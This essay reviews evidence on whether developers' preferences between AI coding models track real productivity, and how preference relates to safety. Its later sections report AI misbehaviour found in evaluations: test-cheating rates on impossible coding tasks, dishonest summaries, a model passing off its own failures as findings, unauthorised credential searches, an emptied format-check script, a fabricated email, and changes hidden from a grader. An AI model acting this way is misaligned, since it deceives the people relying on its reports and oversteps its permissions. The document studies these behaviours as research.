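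The estimated effect of Fable 5 was +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +4.3. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if Fable 5's availability had not changed. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before the release. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should be zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of Fable 5.

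Hua also followed 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five releases between April and September 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones on SWE-bench Pro. These developers chose to switch, so this part of the study is less like an experiment, but its estimates are more precise.

| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switching to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
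| Merged within 7 days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within 1 hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Pull requests with a failed automated check | not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Pull requests merged per week | not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

The weekly figure covers six releases and compares developers who switched with others who didn't.

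Only nine developers in the sample switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic's testers had favoured 70% of the time, in the week after the launch. The interval for the change in their merge rate runs from −51 to +61 points.

### How far could the merge rate have moved?

Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, which left little room for a better model to raise the merge rate. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 20.0% of tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so Fable 5 failed about a third fewer. During the suspension, the affected developers left about 8% of their pull requests unmerged. Reducing that share by a third would raise the merge rate by just under three points. Hua's estimate for pull requests that actually used Fable 5 is +2.7 points, with an interval of −2.6 to +8.0.

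The suspension results are therefore consistent with both a model that made no difference and one whose benchmark advantage carried over in full. This calculation counts every unmerged pull request as a model failure, but developers also drop changes they no longer want. Those cases leave even less room for improvement, which makes an advantage even harder to detect.

The five upgrades are stronger evidence. The new models failed between 14% and 51% fewer benchmark tasks than their predecessors. Developers had left about 5% of their pull requests unmerged in the week before upgrading, so leaving a quarter fewer unmerged would have raised the merge rate by a little over one percentage point. The interval for the actual change, −1.9 to +0.2 points, excludes a rise that large. After subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch, the interval is −3.1 to +0.9, which narrowly excludes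 it, or −2.5 to +2.5 if every developer counts equally, which does not.

Hua checked two measures that had more room to rise. About three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't rise after the upgrade. The merge rate among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before the upgrade didn't rise either, although the interval was wide (−6.9 to +4.3 points).

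A further difficulty is that developers usually merge their own pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median wait was under half an hour. A merge in this data is therefore mostly a developer's own decision that the work is finished, and, as with a preference vote, the developer may have overlooked a fault. If better models mainly write code that stands up to a careful reviewer, these merges would hardly show it. Hua also counted how often someone later reversed a change, but found only 17 cases among 5,878 merged pull requests, too few to compare models.

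Developers may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down the merge rate even as they achieved more. Hua found no sign of this in the length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share of new features. These are crude indicators of difficulty, since a two-line fix for an obscure bug can take longer than a long, routine new page. Pull requests that named Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines than the same developers' other pull requests, with an interval of −9% to +48%, so a substantial shift towards larger tasks is possible.

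Comparing all users of two models at one time is much less reliable than following the same people. In July and August, the merge rate for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 was 2.6 percentage points higher than for those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only work by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. A public ranking of models by merge rate would largely reflect differences between the people who chose them.

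The sample is also narrow, because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Hua repeated the suspension analysis on all the pull requests the affected developers opened and got +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 accounted for so little of that work (14% in its first days and 2% after it returned) that any effect would have been diluted almost to nothing.

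The study's title overstates its findings, because the interval for weekly output includes a gain of 10%, which any employer would want. The study also couldn't measure time saved, which would take a randomised trial. Its most useful finding is that successive releases made no visible difference to whether developers finished the tasks they chose to hand over to the models. Hua suspects that the older models could already do most of those tasks. That would explain the result even if the benchmark gains were real, since developers rarely hand over the hard problems on which the new models did better.

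### Which models people keep using

Fable 5 was named in 82.3% of the affected developers' pull requests during its first three days, and in 26.9% during the two weeks after access returned on July 1. Economists call evidence from choices like these revealed preference. They infer what people want from what they choose when choosing means giving something up.

Some of the fall comes from how Hua collected the data. Hua chose these developers because they had used Fable 5 in those three days, so the first figure was bound to be high. In the later period, another 33.7% of their pull requests carried a Claude label without a model's name, and most of those came from one developer who had customised the label. Without them, Fable 5's share is about 41%.

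That is still only half the original share, and there are several possible reasons. Many people try a new model in its first days to see what it can do. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned, and until July 7 subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Fable 5 was also expensive. Sečkár's *Lacnejší model Anthropicu predbehol jeho vlajkovú loď* gives its launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* adds that some users balked at its guardrails. Tasks could also pass to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, as happened in about one in five of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Developers could have used Fable 5 less for any of these reasons while still believing that it was the better model for programming.

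Spending data show a similar decline. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price. Nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Mint reports that companies facing rising bills had realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks.

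A high price doesn't always put developers off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but two days after it arrived on Vercel's gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models. In its first 12 days, its share of the gateway's total spending was more than twice that of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier at the same price. Buyers evidently thought Astra was worth the extra money, although it isn't clear from these figures whether that was because of the quality of its work.

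The answer also depends on whether one counts tokens, spending or teams. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, another gateway, went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models costing $5 or more. But a cheap model that sorts millions of emails can use far more tokens than an expensive one that redesigns a database, even if the redesign is worth more to the company. On Vercel's gateway in August, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens but accounted for 14% of spending. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that Opus 5.5 received the most money of any model in October, while more teams used Sonnet 5.5 (26%) than Opus 5.5 (18%).

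Low usage of an expensive model can be a sign that people are using it well. In Anthropic's interview *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, describes giving routine work to lighter models and keeping Fable 5 for the hardest problems. In Schmidt's private test, landing a rocket on the moon in a flight simulator, an Opus model tried for at least 12 hours without success, and Fable 5 succeeded in about two. This is one anecdote from promotional material, but if many developers divide their work this way, a model that extends what AI can do might account for a tiny share of their usage.

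Novelty also complicates these figures. TechRadar reports that Vercel found a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a "half-life" of about six weeks. Any single month's data will therefore tend to make new models look popular and older ones look as if developers have rejected them. Comparing two models at the same age would be fairer than comparing them on the same date.

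### When users noticed what tests missed

Developers' impressions have sometimes been more accurate than a company's own tests. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirmed the decline and traced it to three faults in how the company ran its models.

The first fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The system tended to send a user's later requests to the same servers, so the fault affected a few users badly while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third could drop the most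 likely next word from a model's options.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result counts such a run as a success, but the person watching has seen the model go wrong and waited for it to recover. There were also more users than test cases, and many users knew from the previous week how well the same model normally handled their project.

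It happened again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the harness that made Claude Code worse:

- On March 4, it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, so models thought less before acting. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
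- On April 16, it told models to keep their messages short. A wider set of tests later found that this cost 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The reasoning bug had got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The short-message instruction had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

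Complaints were slow to reveal the problem. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. By the time *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints on April 14, Anthropic had already reversed two of the three changes and had not yet made the third. It published its explanation on April 23. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

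Users could tell that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause. Their complaints that Claude had become less intelligent seemed to be about the model, but in April the causes were a setting, a bug and an instruction in the software around it. Anthropic had lowered the effort setting partly because people complained that Opus 4.6 thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, then raised it again because people complained about the results.

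These two episodes also make user complaints look more reliable than they may be, because Anthropic wrote them up after finding real faults. Nobody has published a count of the times when users insisted that a model had declined and engineers found nothing. Without that count, we cannot judge how worrying a new wave of complaints should be.

The spring faults also affect the interpretation of other evidence. Claude Code users who tried Sonnet 4.6 on its default setting in late March got less thinking from it than users did in February, although the model name was the same. In Hua's data, the estimate for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the lowest of the five, at −4.1 points (−9.7 to +1.6). The week after Opus 4.7's release included the four days when Claude Code included an instruction for both models to keep their messages short.

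## Experiments that check developers' impressions against results

Anthropic could confirm that its users were right about Claude Code because its engineers eventually found the faults. Usually nobody has anything to check a developer's impression against. A few studies have recorded both developers' impressions of an AI tool and the results of their work, and in the best known of them the results contradicted the impressions.

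### The 2025 trial

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks themselves, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

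The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their completion times by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%.

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 80. METR and others often cite this gap of about 40 percentage points. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the gap could be as small as 22 points or as large as 59. Even at the low end, the developers were slightly slower with AI.

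The mistake is easier to understand because no developer did the same task twice. Someone who had just fixed a bug with AI had to guess how long it would have taken by hand, and couldn't check the guess. The researchers could compare average times across many randomly assigned tasks, which no developer could do from memory.

The result is also narrow. The participants knew their projects very well, which may have left less for an assistant to add, and their tools are now well over a year old. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), all participants had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Times on a fixed task are easy to compare, but writing a small program from scratch is very different from maintaining a large old one. METR let developers bring their own work, which made its result more relevant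 to their jobs. However, this also let them keep some of that work out of the study, which became a serious problem when METR tried to repeat the study.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began the second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in a February update and warned that they were unreliable.

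| Developers | Period | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect.

The design required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing share refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take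 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the developer withholds from the study three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is 17%, and the study will report about half of the real benefit.

Some developers also left submitted tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out made work without AI look faster than it was. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so the times were not for identical work. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they did other work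 while they waited.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, based on conversations with participants. It also regards its raw estimates as a likely lower bound, because the developers with the highest expectations of AI were missing from the data, as were the tasks that participants expected it to speed up most. The lower-bound argument assumes developers can tell, at least roughly, which tasks AI will speed up most. If their expectations were unrelated to the actual speedup, withholding those tasks wouldn't bias the result.

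The 2025 trial found that developers' estimates of AI's benefit were too high on average. This doesn't undermine the assumption that developers know which tasks benefit most, because a developer can overestimate the benefit on every task and still judge correctly where it is largest.

The refusals are also evidence of a strong preference, because people were turning down paid work on projects they had chosen. One participant in the first study felt torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Developers who like AI may also work faster with it, but participants in the first study had thought AI was helping them while it was slowing them down.

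### Asking 349 people how much AI helps

With its trial in difficulty, METR also surveyed 349 people in technical work between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, in three differently worded questions, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

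Speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quicker. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does not speed up the other 90%, the academic's overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But the academic would not have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little.

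The three value questions were partly a consistency check. Respondents estimated how long it would take them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without it. Someone who says that a month's work would take two months without AI should also say that they could have produced half the value in one month without it. The answers were moderately correlated, but differed more than METR expected. METR discarded ten respondents (3%) whose answers had too many anomalies, and only about a third of respondents had none. The most common anomaly was reporting shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

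Developers' answers can be consistent and still wrong, as in the 2025 trial, where they predicted a 24% saving beforehand and reported a 20% saving afterwards. In the survey, seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group in the survey. They may know from METR's earlier trial that people overestimate AI's benefits, and have adjusted their answers towards the truth. Alternatively, they may have adjusted too far, or AI may help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Adjusting correctly and adjusting too far would both lead to low answers, so telling them apart would require measuring how much AI actually helps METR's staff.

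The medians are hard to generalize beyond the sample. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and response rates were much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. People with strong opinions about AI were probably the most willing to finish a long survey about it.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer came to 29% of their salary for that period. This is consistent with large benefits, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and employers receive most of the value of an employee's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher would trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of their team's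 staff.

OpenAI also estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers who do different kinds of work could therefore disagree about how useful the agents are and both be right.

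### Estimating a speed-up and choosing between models

METR's trial found a large error in developers' estimates of the time AI saved them. It did not test whether developers can choose the better of two models, because the researchers randomised access to AI and left the choice of model to the participants. The two judgments differ because a developer who says that AI saves a fifth of their time is comparing their work with an imagined version done by hand, while one who chooses Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.5 is comparing two models.

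Developers can misjudge how much AI models help them and still correctly choose the one that helps more. A developer who overestimates every model's benefit by the same amount will still rank the models correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too low will still show which of two people is heavier.

Let a and b be the percentages of time that models A and B really save, and let x and y be the amounts by which the developer overestimates them. The developer will think A is faster when

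a + x > b + y

If developers overestimate the time savings from two models by the same amount, the errors cancel and they still choose the model that saves more time. Suppose the old model slows them down by 5%, the new one speeds them up by 5%, and they overestimate both by 39 points, as in the trial. They will believe that the old model saves 34% and the new one 44%, so they will correctly choose the new one despite being badly wrong about both.

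Developers can choose the wrong model if they overestimate one model's time savings more than the other's. Suppose the old model saves a developer 5% of their time and the new one adds 5%, but the new one writes such clear and confident summaries that the developer overestimates its savings by 45 percentage points and the old one's by only 30. The developer will believe that the new model saves 40% and the old one 35%, and will choose the new model even though it is slower.

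The 2025 trial doesn't show whether a 59% preference for one model over another is reliable, because that depends on how much developers' overestimate of AI's benefit varies between models. Comparing two models may be easier than comparing AI with no AI. A person who sees two solutions side by side doesn't have to imagine either, and someone who tries two models in the same month remembers both clearly, whereas many developers last worked without AI a long time ago. But two successive models usually differ much less than AI and no AI, so a smaller error is enough to reverse the choice. And if people overestimate AI because it makes work feel easier, they will overestimate the most pleasant models by the most. Several of the reasons Anthropic's testers gave for preferring Sonnet 4.6, such as less frustration in long sessions, concern how pleasant it is to use.

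### Preferences and performance in RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores and programmers' preferences with how much work the programmers got done. Its 243 participants solved programming problems with help from one of seven models, which either completed their code or answered questions in a chat window. Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, although the gains were not proportional to the differences in score. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance.

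The participants weren't choosing between models, so this result may be weaker evidence against preference surveys than it seems. In an earlier round with 213 programmers, described in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven conditions. One condition had no AI, and the other six each provided one model in one format. Participants who had AI were therefore reacting to a single assistant, without a better or worse one to compare it with.

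Each programmer in RealHumanEval used only one model, which makes their preferences a noisier measure. If a programmer who is delighted with any help gets the weaker model, and one who is impatient with all help gets the stronger one, the weaker model will look more popular. Having both people try both models would remove this problem, because each person's general enthusiasm would affect both ratings equally. RealHumanEval is a good reason to distrust ratings of a single model, such as the star ratings some coding tools collect, when few people have rated it. It is much weaker evidence about pairwise preferences. Its models also included CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, which were far less capable than the models developers choose between now.

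### What maintainers would accept

If developers often choose a model that scores no higher on benchmarks, they may be mistaken, or they may have noticed something the benchmarks don't measure. Careful reviewers can help determine which is true.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review of AI-written code by project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. SWE-bench Verified scores models with automatic tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects that supplied the benchmark's tasks. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to the code) from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 patches by humans that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

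The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had once been good enough to merge, so expert judgement is evidently noisy too. METR therefore expressed each model's score as a percentage of the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models averaged 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

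METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on only 47 patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A rough calculation with that range puts the gap at about 18 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

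The differences between models are more relevant to preference surveys. Out of 95 tasks, the three models passed the tests on nearly the same number, with 60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Opus 4 was an older flagship and Sonnet 4.5 a newer mid-tier model, like Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer who preferred Sonnet 4.5 could have been responding to a real improvement that barely showed in the benchmark scores. However, METR's reviewers were experts on the projects and read every patch to judge it. People who try a new model on their own work may look less closely, so the review shows that there was an improvement to notice, but not that ordinary users notice it.

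METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on the models' capability, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The study is strong evidence that SWE-bench scores overstate how much code is ready to merge, but weaker evidence that they overstate the speed of progress. Models improved about 10 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' verdicts than by the tests, but the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only the models that had been the best at their release.

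### Grading real office work

The research group Epoch AI has applied a similar method to work beyond programming. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A model's score is the percentage of these items it satisfies.

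In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, but every one of their outputs would still have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of its test runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models, which might well have impressed a reader who saw only the final report.

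Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on that index. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi collected comments on Astra from dozens of people and described the feedback as mostly negative. Many said it was extremely intelligent but bad at working out what they wanted. Every reported that nobody on its 30-person team who tried the model had switched back to it, and that it stopped too early when building software from start to finish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

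Users may have noticed a real difference that the index misses. In Epoch's October test, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that required judgement. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. But the users knew which model they were using and could read one another's complaints, so their shared dislike of it doesn't prove that it worked less well for them.

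GPT-6.2 Astra was unpopular with most users, but people with very hard, precisely stated problems often thought better of it. Several praised its mathematics, and one said it had finished a project they had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. A poll of all users would probably have ranked Astra well behind, which may have been fair for most people's work, but would have hidden that it was the better choice for some of the hardest problems.

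### An experiment that would test the choice

Nobody has run a trial that directly tests whether developers prefer the model that helps them more. The suspension of Fable 5 forced developers to switch models, but Hua recorded only what they merged, not what they thought of the models.

A better experiment could borrow most of METR's 2025 design. Developers would list their tasks in advance, and researchers would randomly assign each one to model A or model B, using the same harness and hiding the models' names. Developers would rate the model's work on each task and, at the end, say which model they would keep. The researchers would measure how much of the developer's own time each task took, including any repairs in the following weeks. A maintainer who didn't know which model had done the work would review it.

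This would avoid the main problem with METR's second study. Participants could use AI on every task, so people who refuse to work without it could take part and would have little reason to hold back the tasks best suited to it. It would still be difficult to measure how long each task takes when someone runs several agents at once.

The trial would have to be large. METR's first study had 246 tasks and a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would be enough to detect a moderate difference between two models, but it would take about 3,400 tasks if they varied as much as METR's did. The result would apply only to those two models.

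In a cheaper version, researchers would give both models the same task and let the developer choose between the two patches. Maintainers would then review both without knowing which the developer had picked. The useful cases are those where the maintainers accept only one patch. If developers chose the accepted patch in 60% of those cases, researchers would need about 260 of them to distinguish the developers' choices reliably from guessing, by Lee's rule of thumb. The figure would probably not be close to 100%, since METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Researchers could also ask some developers to choose within a minute and others to run and read the code first, to see how much accuracy depends on time spent. This version couldn't measure what it is like to work with a model for a week.

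Either version could include a pair in which both options are the same model, but one is instructed to describe its work more confidently. The code should be equally good on average. If developers still reported that the confident version had saved them more time, their overestimates would depend on how a model presents its work. They could then prefer a worse model because it sounds more confident.

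## Preference and the qualities that matter for safety

A developer who picks a model because it sounds confident may lose time when it is wrong. Misplaced confidence becomes a safety problem if the model's code stores other people's passwords or the model works unsupervised for hours. Honesty about results, secure code, staying within instructions and resistance to misuse all matter for safety. Anthropic's testers mentioned some of these qualities when they explained why they preferred Sonnet 4.6. If developers preferred models with all of them, a company could make its models safer by giving developers what they like.

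People can base their preferences only on what they notice before they vote, so it helps to sort the failures that matter for safety by when they come to light. Visible failures appear during the work and include ignored instructions, unwanted changes and claims of success that the next test run disproves. Delayed failures, such as security flaws and code that nobody can maintain, appear weeks or years later. An ordinary user will probably never see invisible failures, such as help given to a criminal or harmful conduct that occurs once in many thousands of sessions.

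A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two models are equally good apart from one kind of fault, and a developer who notices the fault in only one model's work always chooses the other model. The new model's preference rate is then

p = 1/2 + d(f₁ − f₂)/2

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of tasks on which the old and new models commit the fault, and d is the chance that the developer notices it before voting. If the new model halves its false claims of success from 20% of tasks to 10%, and developers notice 80% of them, it wins 54% of comparisons. If it halves its security flaws from 20% to 10%, and developers notice 2% of them, it wins 50.1%. By Lee's rule of thumb, a survey would need about 1,600 votes to detect the first improvement and 2.6 million to detect the second.

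Preference should therefore be a fair guide to visible qualities, a poor guide to delayed ones, and no guide to invisible ones unless those improve along with something users can see.

### Honesty and restraint in Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic's testers said that Sonnet 4.6 made fewer false claims of success than Opus 4.5. The closest measurement in Anthropic's system card is how often each model cheated on coding tasks that were impossible as specified, with and without an instruction not to cheat. An honest model would report the problem rather than, for example, write code that satisfies the tests without doing the job.

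| Model | Cheated, no instruction | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |

Sonnet 4.6 cheated less than Opus 4.5 in both conditions, which matches the testers' preference. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 is less clear. Testers preferred Sonnet 4.6 by 70% to 30%, and it cheated less when nobody had told it not to. But Sonnet 4.5 responded better to the instruction not to cheat, so a developer who routinely forbids shortcuts might have been better off with Sonnet 4.5 in this respect. Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for these rates, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

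Anthropic also scored the models' conduct in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 in following instructions, checking its work, avoiding destructive commands, working efficiently and changing course when something failed. Testers could see most of these things, and several match what they reported. Honesty improved less, perhaps because there was little room to improve. According to a GitHub summary of Anthropic's later figures, Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.9 out of 10 for honesty, the same as Opus 4.6, but only 7.0 for efficiency.

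*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's system card for those models, reports a much worse result for Sonnet 4.6. In a test of whether models summarise their coding work honestly, 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. The same model can score 9.9 for honesty in one test and fail two thirds of another because the tests create different incentives to be dishonest. The 65.2% figure probably overstates how often Sonnet 4.6 misled people in ordinary work.

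Testers who report that a model makes fewer false claims can count only the ones they noticed. A model that made just as many false claims would get the same praise if they were harder to check. The impossible tasks offer some reassurance, because the cheating there was counted whether or not a user would have noticed it.

### Doing too much

Testers also praised Sonnet 4.6 for building no more than they had asked for. Yet Anthropic found that it sometimes took more initiative than expected, especially in coding. When someone asked the model to fetch Slack messages during a trial by Anthropic's staff, it searched the file system for login tokens and for a key to decrypt browser cookies. In another case, it got past a code-formatting check by replacing the checking script with an empty one.

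These findings are compatible with the testers' judgments. Overengineering leaves extra code for the developer to read and delete, but an unauthorised search for passwords may leave nothing except the messages the developer wanted. A developer who looks only at the result may even prefer the model that ran the search. To find such cases, Anthropic asked its staff what had surprised them and also had another model monitor about 10% of Sonnet 4.6's actions in Claude Code.

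The problem was worse when the model operated a computer by clicking and typing on screen. Anthropic gave models tasks that could not be completed in the intended way and found that Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to use an unapproved workaround. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made up the contents and sent the email itself. According to the GitHub summary, the rate of such workarounds was 34.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and between 24% and 25% for Opus 4.6. Telling the model not to overreach easily reduced the behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, but had not done so in Opus 4.6.

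Anthropic says the result was consistent with informal reports from its staff, so people did notice this fault when their use of the model exposed it. The 59% preference came from Claude Code, where testers would rarely have seen the model control a screen. A preference for a model in one tool is weak evidence of how it behaves in another, even for qualities that users can see.

A later model can improve on some measures of honesty and get worse on others. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compared Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 on eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. Sonnet 5.5 did better on seven and about the same on the eighth, evasiveness about sensitive topics. But it did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will state something it believes to be false when pressed. It also gave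 more correct answers to factual questions, and slightly more wrong ones, because it declined fewer questions.

A developer would notice some of these changes sooner than others. People tend to discover false reports of finished work when they run the program, but they may never notice a wrong fact that is stated fluently. In another of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5.5 summarised sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automatic grader, and it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. In the other 3.8%, a user who trusted the summary would have had no reason to look further.

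### Code that works but isn't secure

Security flaws are a clear example of a delayed failure. A login page with a serious vulnerability can look and behave like a safe one until someone attacks it.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding agents write code that works but is insecure. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. One set of tests checks whether each solution works, and another checks whether it is secure. Using the open-source harness SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 61% of the requests, but solutions that were both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were vulnerable. Adding hints to the requests about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

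The researchers chose these requests because human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities when they carried them out. The tasks are therefore riskier than average, and the result doesn't imply that five sixths of all AI-written features are insecure. It does show that a developer who tries out a feature, sees that it works and votes accordingly can miss most of the flaws in code like this.

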